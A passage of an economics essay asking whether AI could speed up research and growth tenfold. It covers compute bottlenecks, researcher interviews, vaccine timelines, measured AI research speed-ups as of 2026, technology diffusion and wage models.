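Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily substitute one for the other should buy far more computing power per researcher. Whitfill and Wu looked for this response at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58.

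Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its best models, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful as AI models grow. These experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, even though each unit of computing power had become cheaper. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero, the value for left and right shoes.

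In the formula used earlier for shoes and shoelaces, having 1,000 times as many researchers but no extra computing power multiplies research effort by about 330 if σ is 2.58, and leaves it unchanged if σ is zero. If σ is above 1 and the returns to research are high enough, better software could lead to an explosion without more chips. If σ is below 1, an explosion also requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

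Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing for most of these, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the estimate near zero, because it fixes the number of full-size experiments that every company could run.

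The higher estimate, 2.58, is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as similar in every check they made, but the estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. Their model makes an explosion implausible below 1, so the study doesn't settle whether one is plausible.

The versions differ mainly in whether small experiments can predict what happens in large models. Whitfill and Wu give the example of researchers who can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth of full size, so they could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. If AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments, computing power would become less of a limit. If they were better than people only by a fixed amount, they would still reach the limit, but later.

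Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company needs chips to run its AI researchers and train its next model, as well as for experiments. The more chips it uses to run the researchers, the fewer it has left for their experiments.

### Thirty copies of each colleague

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports March 2024 interviews on this question with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would give 900 times the labour. Computing power for experiments would keep growing as it had in recent years, and the copies would have their own chips to run on.

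The researchers thought AI progress might then be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. The table shows their individual answers, converted into speed-ups.

| Researcher | Over three to five years' worth of progress | Over ten years' worth or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | no estimate |
| 3 | no estimate | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
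| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 |

Even the highest estimate is below 30, the square root of 900. The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expected a burst that would soon slow down, whereas researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow.

The researchers also disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. Researcher 5 thought experiments would go 5% faster if none ever had a bug, while researchers 3 and 4 thought they would go two to five times as fast. A bug could include a misguided question that someone noticed only after running the experiment. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale ranged from 5% to tenfold.

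One researcher suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and that AI might pick more of the good ones, but another thought competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as possible. Small experiments are also limited because some methods work only in large models. A researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

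Five guesses about an imaginary company are weak evidence, particularly because Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts and thinks they probably expect faster progress than most. One was also glad to hear that others saw computing power as a limit, because an explosion from software alone "just sounds terrifying". Still, the researchers knew how time was spent at their companies, and none expected anything close to a 900-fold speed-up.

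### Ways round the limits

AI researchers could replace some of today's experiments with simulations. An accurate model of the human body would let a drug developer reject bad drugs without testing them on anyone. But researchers have to check a simulation against real measurements before they can trust it, and for much of biology those measurements don't exist. A researcher interviewed by Forethought thought AI should focus on new kinds of laboratory that produce results much faster, because real-world data in fields such as robotics and fusion would arrive very slowly.

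Robots could run those laboratories day and night. A week has 168 hours, and a technician works about 40 of them, so a robot at the same bench could do about four times as much even if it moved no faster. It could also start the next experiment as soon as a result came in, which would shorten the gaps between experiments but not the time cells take to grow.

Laboratories could also run many experiments at once. If a test takes a year, a thousand laboratories can run a thousand tests in that year, although nobody gets an answer before it ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that fixed delays of a few years would postpone, but not prevent, a decade containing a century's worth of progress. If research went ten times as fast from today but every result took three extra years to arrive, the next decade would still bring 73 years' worth of progress at the old pace, with three in the first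 three years and 70 in the remaining seven.

This works when the delay occurs only once, but not when each discovery needs the result of the one before. Suppose a field's next century of progress consists of 20 such steps (an invented number), and each takes at least a year. That progress would take at least 20 years however many laboratories there were, so the speed-up would be at most fivefold. Even if research were supposedly running at 1,000 times its usual speed, the field would complete at most one step a year.

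Amodei would reply that most big discoveries in biology may not depend on one another. He may be right about the past, but if researchers made all the independent discoveries at once, only those that had to wait for earlier discoveries would remain.

### The Covid-19 vaccines as a test

The vaccine programmes of 2020 had almost unlimited money and the attention of many of the world's best researchers. These are the main dates for the vaccine that Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health.

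| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | |
| Researchers settle the vaccine's design | 13 January | 2 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 63 |
| Main trial begins | 27 July | 133 |
| First results from the main trial | 16 November | 112 |
| US regulator authorises emergency use | 18 December | 32 |

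Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days. Infinitely fast thinking would have saved more than those two days, because researchers also had to plan trials and analyse results, but most of the year was spent making doses, recruiting volunteers and waiting. The design was quick only because of years of earlier research on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses, which faster thinking might have shortened a great deal.

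Doing many things at once helped most. The US government paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether they would work, and it backed several vaccines in case some failed. A trial can also sometimes save time by using more people. The main trial had 30,000 volunteers, and its first results came after 95 of them had fallen ill with Covid-19, 90 of whom had received a placebo. With twice as many volunteers, it would have reached 95 cases in about half the time once everyone had received both doses.

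Simulation and a better choice of experiments couldn't have replaced the vaccine trial, because no model could reliably predict how well the vaccine would protect people. Laboratory robots would have made little difference, since the volunteers had to be exposed to the virus in their ordinary lives. The severity of the epidemic shortened the trial because it exposed them sooner.

Some of the waiting came from rules. The doses were 28 days apart, and the regulator wanted about two months of follow-up after the second dose for at least half of the volunteers. Those requirements alone would have taken nearly three months, even if everybody had received the first dose on the same day. Amodei says that the vaccines took nine months and that two would arguably have been enough. His nine months matches the time from the first volunteer to authorisation. Finishing in two months would have required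 regulators to accept less evidence of safety. Deliberately infecting volunteers would have shown sooner whether the vaccine worked, but it wouldn't have revealed side effects that take months to appear.

Before Covid-19, the fastest new vaccine took about four years, for mumps in the 1960s, and most took far longer. The crash programme for Covid-19 took about a quarter as long as the mumps vaccine, without AI doing the researchers' work, which suggests that much of the usual delay in medicine isn't biological. But Covid-19 was a favourable case, because the vaccine worked extremely well and the disease spread fast enough to test it. Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s and still don't have a design that works, so faster thinking might help there far more than it could have in 2020.

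## What the research speed-ups measured so far show

The limits described so far come from models, interviews and past projects. By late 2026, researchers had also used AI long enough for people to measure its effects. The reported speed-ups range from none to several hundredfold. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people measured: the time spent on one task, the number of findings, their quality, or progress itself.

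### Months of work in an hour

Andy Hall's *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* describes one of the largest time savings. Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, gave Anthropic's AI model Claude a study of voting by mail that he had published in 2020. The study compared counties in California, Utah and Washington, which began mailing a ballot to every registered voter in different years. In under an hour, Claude collected newer election results, wrote the code, ran the analysis and drafted a paper. It reproduced all twelve figures in the original study's main tables. With the newer elections included, voting by mail raised turnout by about two percentage points and didn't systematically help the Democrats.

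The original study took several months. If that means three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, Claude was about 500 times as fast. But Claude started from a finished study, whose researchers had already chosen the question, noticed that the different dates made a fair comparison possible, and worked out how to make that comparison. The 500-fold figure therefore applies to repeating and extending a study, and nobody knows how long Claude would have needed to come up with the original one.

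As an outside check on this result, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, repeated the work by hand and compared every line. The student found some mistakes, but the correlation between Claude's data and the hand-collected data was above 0.99. That is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because for figures such as vote counts, a correlation depends mostly on the biggest counties, and Claude could get several small ones badly wrong without lowering it much. The check also required repeating the whole job by hand, so AI would save no time if every AI study needed one.

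Hall bases his claim that AI already multiplies research by ten on his laboratory's output, which included more than half a dozen projects in two months. He also hired more than ten research fellows, so some of the increase came from extra people. He had expected to need fewer people, but hired more because he found that someone had to supply the ideas and judgement for each project. Hall's essay appeared in a series that OpenAI paid for, though the publisher kept editorial control.

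Researchers' estimates of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them about 20%. AI tools have improved too much since then for the 19% figure to indicate their effect now, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to time the work rather than rely on researchers' estimates.

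Speed-ups calculated from elapsed time can be misleading. In September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that this took about 88 hours and that the problem was nearly 90 years old. Dividing one by the other gives a speed-up of about 9,000, but mathematicians hadn't worked on the problem day and night for 90 years, and OpenAI's model could draw on what they had published. OpenAI also used a large swarm of AI agents, so the total work came to far more than 88 hours.

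### Seven hundred mathematics papers

OpenAI's record in mathematics changed a great deal within a year. In October 2025, one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found published solutions that the list's keeper had missed. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture that was still open. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, and on 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of related results.

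OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It published 372 groups of results, or about one for every eleven problems. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, each published group took the equivalent of about 32 hours, which is still very little for a research result. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

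Checking has been much slower. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release and revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two relied on it. The withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722 released, and that share is a minimum because nobody could have read most of the 722 in a day.

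Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

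Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but people still have to check that it is the conclusion the paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The result probably stands, but readers can't rely on the paper to learn the method that Lean checked.

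Some of the October manuscripts are hard to learn from. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said he would have thrown it in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. OpenAI published that proof with Lean code, and a group that includes two of the people who proposed the conjecture began to study it. The group stressed that taking part doesn't certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. Another result, on the foundations of particle physics,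 has a 1,147-page proof that OpenAI is keeping private while five physicists examine it.

Even if nearly all the results turn out to be correct, it is hard to say how much AI has multiplied findings in mathematics. Mathematicians write tens of thousands of papers a year, so 722 manuscripts would add a few per cent at most. The multiplier could be large only if the results are unusually important. Some of them would be, but nobody counts how many comparable problems people solve in a normal month. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. That would give it a better record than if it had to answer other people's questions.

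### More code than software

Software has better records than mathematics. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, a study inspired by theirs, Brand (2026) reports that the number of lines of code grew more than tenfold.

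Amdahl's law would explain the gap between 180% and 30% if writing code were about 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else got faster. (The 36% is calculated from the other two figures, not measured.) Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. If AI has since started to help with the rest of the work, such as testing and design, the gap should shrink. Someone who measured only lines of code would have reported a tenfold acceleration.

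### Whether the findings are better

AI might improve science without increasing the number of papers, if researchers used it to write better ones. James Brand looked for changes in both the number and the quality of papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. He collected details of almost every paper from the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000, chosen at random within each subject and year.

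The number of papers on artificial intelligence has more than quadrupled in recent years, but Brand found at most a slight acceleration in most other fields. Researchers who had posted papers before 2020 now appear on more papers each year, mainly because papers have more authors. The increase disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. He also found no jump in theorems per paper or links to published code after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

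To test quality, Brand had GPT-5.4 look for errors in 4,800 mathematical proofs from different years. The AI's own mistakes hardly matter here, because if authors had started checking their proofs with an AI before posting them, their papers should contain fewer of the errors that an AI can catch. Brand found, if anything, more errors in 2025 than in earlier years, including algebra slips that seem easy to fix. He suspects that most authors weren't using AI to check their work.

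Hall writes that the economist John Cochrane gave his 80-page booklet on inflation to an AI reviewing tool, which found a sign error in a differential equation. Cochrane said its comments were among the best he had ever received from a referee.

Brand's results are good evidence that science as a whole hadn't sped up even twofold by the end of 2025, but they can't rule out a smaller gain. If one researcher in ten had doubled their output, the average would have risen by 10%, which would be easy to miss in a field that was already growing. His data on proofs and abstracts also end in 2025, before the systems behind Hall's project and OpenAI's mathematics were available, and a paper can take a year or more to write. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis independently, and Brand used AI for much of the work.

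A more direct test is to ask experts whether AI's research is any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original papers' authors rejected both results. Having spent months on the questions, these authors were well placed to judge the answers, though they may also have been hard on rival versions of their own work. Two papers are also a very small sample. David Yanagizawa-Drott at the University of Zurich is running a larger comparison, in which AI-written economics papers compete with human ones that leading journals have accepted.

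### Could more papers slow science down?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a July 2025 essay, *Could AI slow science?*, that a large increase in papers could harm science. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they cite, stayed constant or slowed. They compare AI tools that help scientists write more papers to extra lanes on a motorway where a toll booth causes the queue.

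Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scientists' limited attention holds back progress. As more papers are published than scientists can read, they turn to work that is already famous, so an author with a strange new idea has less chance of being noticed and more reason to avoid risky work. Universities make this worse by rewarding people for how much they publish. AI can also spread mistakes faster than anyone corrects them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite more than 600 papers in 30 fields with errors in their use of machine learning, most of them from before chatbots existed.

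The history they describe could also have occurred if ideas were getting harder to find and the extra papers did no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this explanation because scientists keep opening new fields where easy discoveries remain. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy suggest that new fields haven't made up for the difficulty in old ones.

One reader objected that the essay is about AI much like the chatbots of 2025, whereas people such as Amodei are predicting what far more capable AI will do. This is fair criticism of the essay's opening, which presents the essay as an answer to those predictions. But the problem of attention remains, because better AI could produce even more results than people can read. Better AI would solve the problem only if it could also judge which results matter, or if other AI systems could build on them without waiting for people to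 catch up.

Hall shares some of the worry. He wants a hundredfold increase in knowledge rather than in papers, and suggests that researchers publish their data and code so that AI can check each result and update it when new data arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI tools that find errors. The two sides disagree more about whether universities and journals will make such changes without being pushed than about which changes would help.

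Brand's data suggest that the flood had hardly begun by 2025, except in AI research. Mathematics in late 2026 is a much better test, and a drawback that the essay didn't emphasise has already appeared there. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Tao fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas. If that happened, the number of solved problems could rise for years while good new questions ran out.

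### What AI companies find in their own research

AI research should speed up before other fields do, because AI companies can use their newest systems before anyone else does and their experiments need no patients or mice. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this by its own metrics, as Fortune (2026) noted.

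OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the research department were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders. The number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since the company began counting in January 2025.

If an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human research effort. With a parallelisation parameter λ of ¾, that would make progress about 2.9 times as fast, provided that computing power for experiments kept up. But most agent-days are probably worth less. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. An agent that watches a training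 run all night may also count as a full day's work. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep up with these figures, and that its computing power has grown a great deal since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

Anthropic's published figures are smaller the closer they come to measuring progress. TokenFeed reports that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code in mid-2026, which the company considered almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. The fourfold gain mentioned earlier came from a survey of 130 employees, and Anthropic thought that was too high as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

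In September, Anthropic published an index that put the share of its AI research "led" by Claude at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. It also said that it had found no sustained doubling of pace. These statements are consistent, because even if AI did 26% of the work perfectly and for nothing, Benjamin Jones's equation would give a speed-up of only about 1.8 with his preferred elasticity. That calculation leaves out the help AI gives with some of the other 74%.

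Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI has automated each, from 0 to 5. AI "leads" a task at level 4, where it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Only level 5 needs little or no human involvement. Anthropic's own models made the ratings for its index, and no outsider appears to have checked them. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still striking, because only a few more such jumps would reach the shares at which large speed-ups become possible.

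### How a tenfold rise would show up

The table sets out the multiplier that each kind of measurement supports so far.

| What people measured | Multiple of the old level | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of repeating and extending a study (Hall) | about 500 | one doctoral student, by hand |
| Coding activity (Demirer and colleagues) | up to 2.8 | academic study |
| Software releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 | academic study |
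| Open problems solved in mathematics | large, but with no baseline | Lean for about 42%, a few experts for some others |
| Papers per established author, with credit shared (Brand) | about 1 up to 2025 | nobody yet |
| Freedom from errors in proofs (Brand) | no better, perhaps worse, in 2025 | nobody yet |
| Pace of research at Anthropic | no sustained doubling | nobody outside the company |

It is believable today that AI has made some research tasks a hundred times faster, but not that it has made any whole field progress ten times faster. The best guess for AI research seems to be a speed-up by a factor of between one and two. Mathematics could turn out to be the exception once people have had time to read the proofs.

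A tenfold speed-up in AI research would be hard to miss. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, ten years of progress in one year would make them about 59,000 times as efficient (3^10), and the computing power needed to train a model to a given test score would fall by 60% every month. Even if the normal pace is only 1.5-fold a year, the lowest estimate given earlier, a tenfold speed-up would bring a 58-fold gain in a year, well above the highest estimate of the normal pace.

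Outsiders could easily miss a doubling of the pace, however. If two years of progress happened in one, the gain at the lowest estimate would be only 2.25-fold, which is about an ordinary year's gain by most of the other estimates. For outsiders to detect the change, a company would have to train models to the same score on the same secret test every few months and publish how much computing power each one took. It would also have to publish how much it spent on experiments, since a company that doubled its chips might speed up without any help from AI researchers.

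In mathematics, findings could be counted fairly if outsiders drew up a list of open problems in advance and AI companies reported every attempt, including the failures. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish its failures, which number in the thousands. To measure progress, mathematicians would also need to track how often other people's later proofs depend on the new results. OpenAI says that its disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May has already led to further work by others, which is an encouraging early sign.

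Medicine has no test as quick as these. The number of new drugs that succeed in their final human trial each year would be a good measure, because it excludes candidates that only look promising. But a drug that AI designed today would take years to reach that trial, so a tenfold acceleration could be well under way before the number rose. Total factor productivity (TFP) would take even longer to show the change, and it also rises when AI does ordinary work more cheaply.

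## What happens between a discovery and its use

A discovery adds to total factor productivity (TFP) only once people use it, and that can take decades. Electric motors ran well in American workshops by the late 1880s, and no regulator held them back, but they didn't raise factory productivity much until the 1920s.

### How the electric motor reached the factory

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in a typical factory. The engine or wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The shafts turned all day even when few machines were running, and a broken shaft could stop work in a whole room.

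Testing the electric motor took a few years. A factory probably first used one in 1883, when motors usually had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable larger ones in 1885, and 250 of them were running by the end of 1886. Engineers then compared their costs with those of steam, and by 1891 they knew that electricity was usually cheaper for a small workshop, while a large factory did better with its own steam engine.

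A new drug would next need a regulator's approval. Electric motors needed no such approval, but somebody had to build power stations, cables and motor factories. In 1889, electric motors in American manufacturing had a total capacity of just over 15,000 horsepower, roughly 0.3% of the power that drove the industry's machines.

Changing how firms worked took longest. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Owners later divided their machines into groups with one motor each, and eventually gave every machine its own. With no shafts overhead, they could arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter buildings. Managers had to learn to plan such factories, and electricians to maintain them.

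Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machines in 1899, about half around 1920 and 78% in 1929. By Devine's figures, output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. In the ten years after 1919, output per hour rose by 72%, and output per unit of capital rose by about half after falling for four decades.

*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for more than a quarter of a century, then about 6% a year from 1919 to 1929. In an earlier version of the paper, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute the change to a new kind of factory built around electricity. Electricity probably wasn't the only cause, since assembly lines were also spreading in those years.

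### Whether the wait has become shorter

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends this work to 31 technologies, including renewable energy and mobile networks, and finds an average of 41 years. The table gives some of their results.

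| Technology | Year of invention | Average years until it reached a country |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These lags end when a technology arrives in a country, and wide use comes later. After arrival, poorer countries use a typical technology only about half as intensively as rich ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that these differences shrink by about 4% a year, so they take about 17 years to halve.

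The lags seem to have become shorter. Fink and colleagues find that a technology's lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later it appeared, which adds up to a fall of two thirds over a century. For rich countries, their equation gives a lag of about 26 years for an invention from 1880 and 13 years for one from 1980.

But the newest figures exaggerate the trend. The data end in 2023, so a country that will take 30 years to adopt a technology from 2009 can't appear in them yet. Recent lags would therefore look short even if adoption were no faster than before. The study's only technologies from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and phone companies could put much of the new equipment on masts they already had.

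Solar power and electric cars have been slower. The 56-year count for solar power starts in 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell that was far too expensive for ordinary use. Much of that time went into making panels cheaper. Faster research could shorten that part, but it would do less for a country that already had cheap panels and was still building the power lines to connect them.

### When better equipment is months away

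Suppose a firm pays $100,000 for a machine that loses 10% of its value to wear each year, while technical progress lowers the price of an equally good new machine by 5% a year. If the firm sells its machine after a year, it gets $85,500. With interest at 5%, that year of use costs the firm $19,500.

If ten years of progress arrived in that one year, an equally good new machine would cost 40% less by the end. The firm would get only about $54,000 for the old one, and the year of use would have cost it $51,000. The machine would have to earn about 2.6 times as much as before to be worth buying. A bank that had lent the firm $70,000 against the machine could not recover the full loan by selling it.

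The firm might do better to wait. Suppose the machine would save it $30,000 a year, ignoring wear. At the ordinary pace, waiting a year saves $10,000 in price and interest but loses the $30,000 the machine would have saved, so the firm buys now. At a tenfold pace, waiting saves $45,000, so the firm waits. A year later the machine costs about $60,000, and waiting another year would save only $27,000 even if the fast pace continued, so the firm buys. In this example, the firm gets its equipment a year later, but the equipment is ten years more advanced.

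At 100 times the present pace, a machine would lose about 9% of its value every week, and few machines earn enough to cover that loss. If managers expected the burst to last only a year, many would wait until it ended and then place far more orders at once than machine makers could fill.

But rapidly falling prices don't always stop firms from buying. At the rate given earlier, the falling price of computing power cuts an AI chip's value by about a quarter each year, yet AI companies have kept buying more. They can accept the loss if they earn enough from the chips in the meantime.

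### Why output can lag far behind technology

Even when a better machine exists, owners keep the old one as long as it earns more than it costs to run, because they have already spent the purchase price. Some older American plants still used electric motors to turn line shafts in the 1960s.

Suppose firms replace a tenth of their machines each year, and a year of tenfold progress makes new machines 10% more productive. Average productivity then rises only about 1% in the following year, and reaching half of the full gain takes between six and seven years.

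Firms could replace equipment faster if the gain were large enough, but there is a lot to replace. As noted earlier, the US capital stock is about $100 trillion and US investment is about $5 trillion a year. Replacing a quarter of the stock would take all of the country's investment for five years. Much of the stock is housing, which new technology might leave alone, but faster research would also compete for investment with the power stations and chip factories that AI needs.

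*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to more than double average incomes eventually, but they don't claim that incomes would double within the decade in which the progress happened.

Software and mathematics need much less investment of this kind. A company can send an update to millions of customers overnight, and a mathematician can use a theorem as soon as she trusts the proof. A new kind of power station needs a site, permits, equipment and a connection to the grid. A new medicine needs clinical trials, then factories that can make it and doctors who will prescribe it. (Heart surgery spread fairly quickly in the table partly because the count starts in 1968, when surgeons could already do it.)

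Even software can take time to bring benefits if its users have to change how they work. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, expect this to apply to AI in research. They say the gain depends on how skilled scientists are at using AI, and that laboratories will have to reorganise their work around it, as factory owners did with the electric motor. The comparison may not hold if AI can do the reorganising, which the electric motor could not.

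Agrawal and colleagues also quote a much lower forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu left out AI's effects on the process of science because he thought large advances of that sort were unlikely within the decade. His forecast is therefore evidence about AI in ordinary jobs, and is little help in predicting what would happen if research sped up tenfold.

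### Who gains first

AI remote workers would affect pay as soon as firms used them in large numbers. In the earlier example of a small economy, a tenfold increase in computer work cut pay for that work to a fifth of its previous level and doubled pay for all other work. The owners of computing power would also gain early, because every AI worker needs a processor. While processors were scarce, their owners could charge nearly as much as the work was worth to customers. As companies built more processors, competition would lower the price and customers would get more of the benefit.

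The patent holder usually benefits from a discovery first, and then users benefit through better and cheaper goods. But discoveries can also hurt workers. Digital cameras, for example, left little work for people who developed film.

Faster research would also shorten how long each discovery makes money. If a firm normally sold a product for ten years before something better replaced it, research at ten times the pace would leave it one year. Users would benefit, but the firm might not develop the product at all. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which research has two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. Investors in the other stage then expect a shorter monopoly, so they invest less, and overall growth falls.

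Cheaper research could offset some of this. If AI cut the whole cost of a discovery to a tenth, a tenth of the profit would be enough to pay for it. But a drug company would still have to pay for trials and factories, which might cost nearly as much as before. Governments might then have to offer prizes or buy the results directly.

### What the models predict for wages

Economists' models differ less on workers' share of income than on wages. In most of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, that share falls towards zero once machines can replace people in nearly all production. Wages may still rise, because a tiny share of a vastly larger output can be more than workers earn today. The models differ mainly in how well machines replace people and whether land and minerals run short.

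| Assumption | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|
| Machines replace people easily but not perfectly, and land isn't scarce | rise rapidly |
| Machines replace people perfectly, and land isn't scarce | stagnate or grow slowly |
| Machines replace people easily but not perfectly, and land is scarce | may rise or fall |
| Machines replace people perfectly, land is scarce, and technology improves only the machines | fall |
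| Machines take over tasks one by one until none remain | rise, then fall |

Wages rise in the first row because people's work still differs slightly from that of machines, and each person has more and more machines to work with. When land is scarce, adding machines leaves less land for each worker, which pulls wages down. If land and minerals receive 5% of income, as in the earlier growth calculation, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is above 20. At that level machines can replace people almost perfectly, so the scarcity of land alone seems unlikely to bring wages down soon.

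Wages could also fall if investors stopped buying tools for people. Suppose robots work alone, while people work with equipment whose owners receive 40% of the income from what those people produce. When robots improve, investors move money from that equipment into robots. In the model, human wages then rise only if the technology for human work improves more than two thirds as fast as the robots do. If robots improved by 9% a year, that technology would have to improve by more than 6% a year, several times the usual rate.

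The last row of the table comes from a study by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. At first, each task that machines take over makes the remaining human work more valuable, but once machines can do everything, people compete with them directly. The later fall in wages isn't certain. Trammell and Korinek point out that the same historical data fit other versions of the equation, in which wages end up higher.

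Automating only research should be better for workers than automating other jobs too, because workers would probably keep a positive share of income. If production still required people, better technology would raise each worker's output and pay. This advantage would last only until the research led to machines that replaced workers.

Even if average wages rise, the gains from AI workers could be very unequal. Ownership of capital and land is far more unequal than income, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of the extra output to go to capital and land owners if labour's share shrinks and governments don't redistribute the gains.

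### Longer lives and GDP

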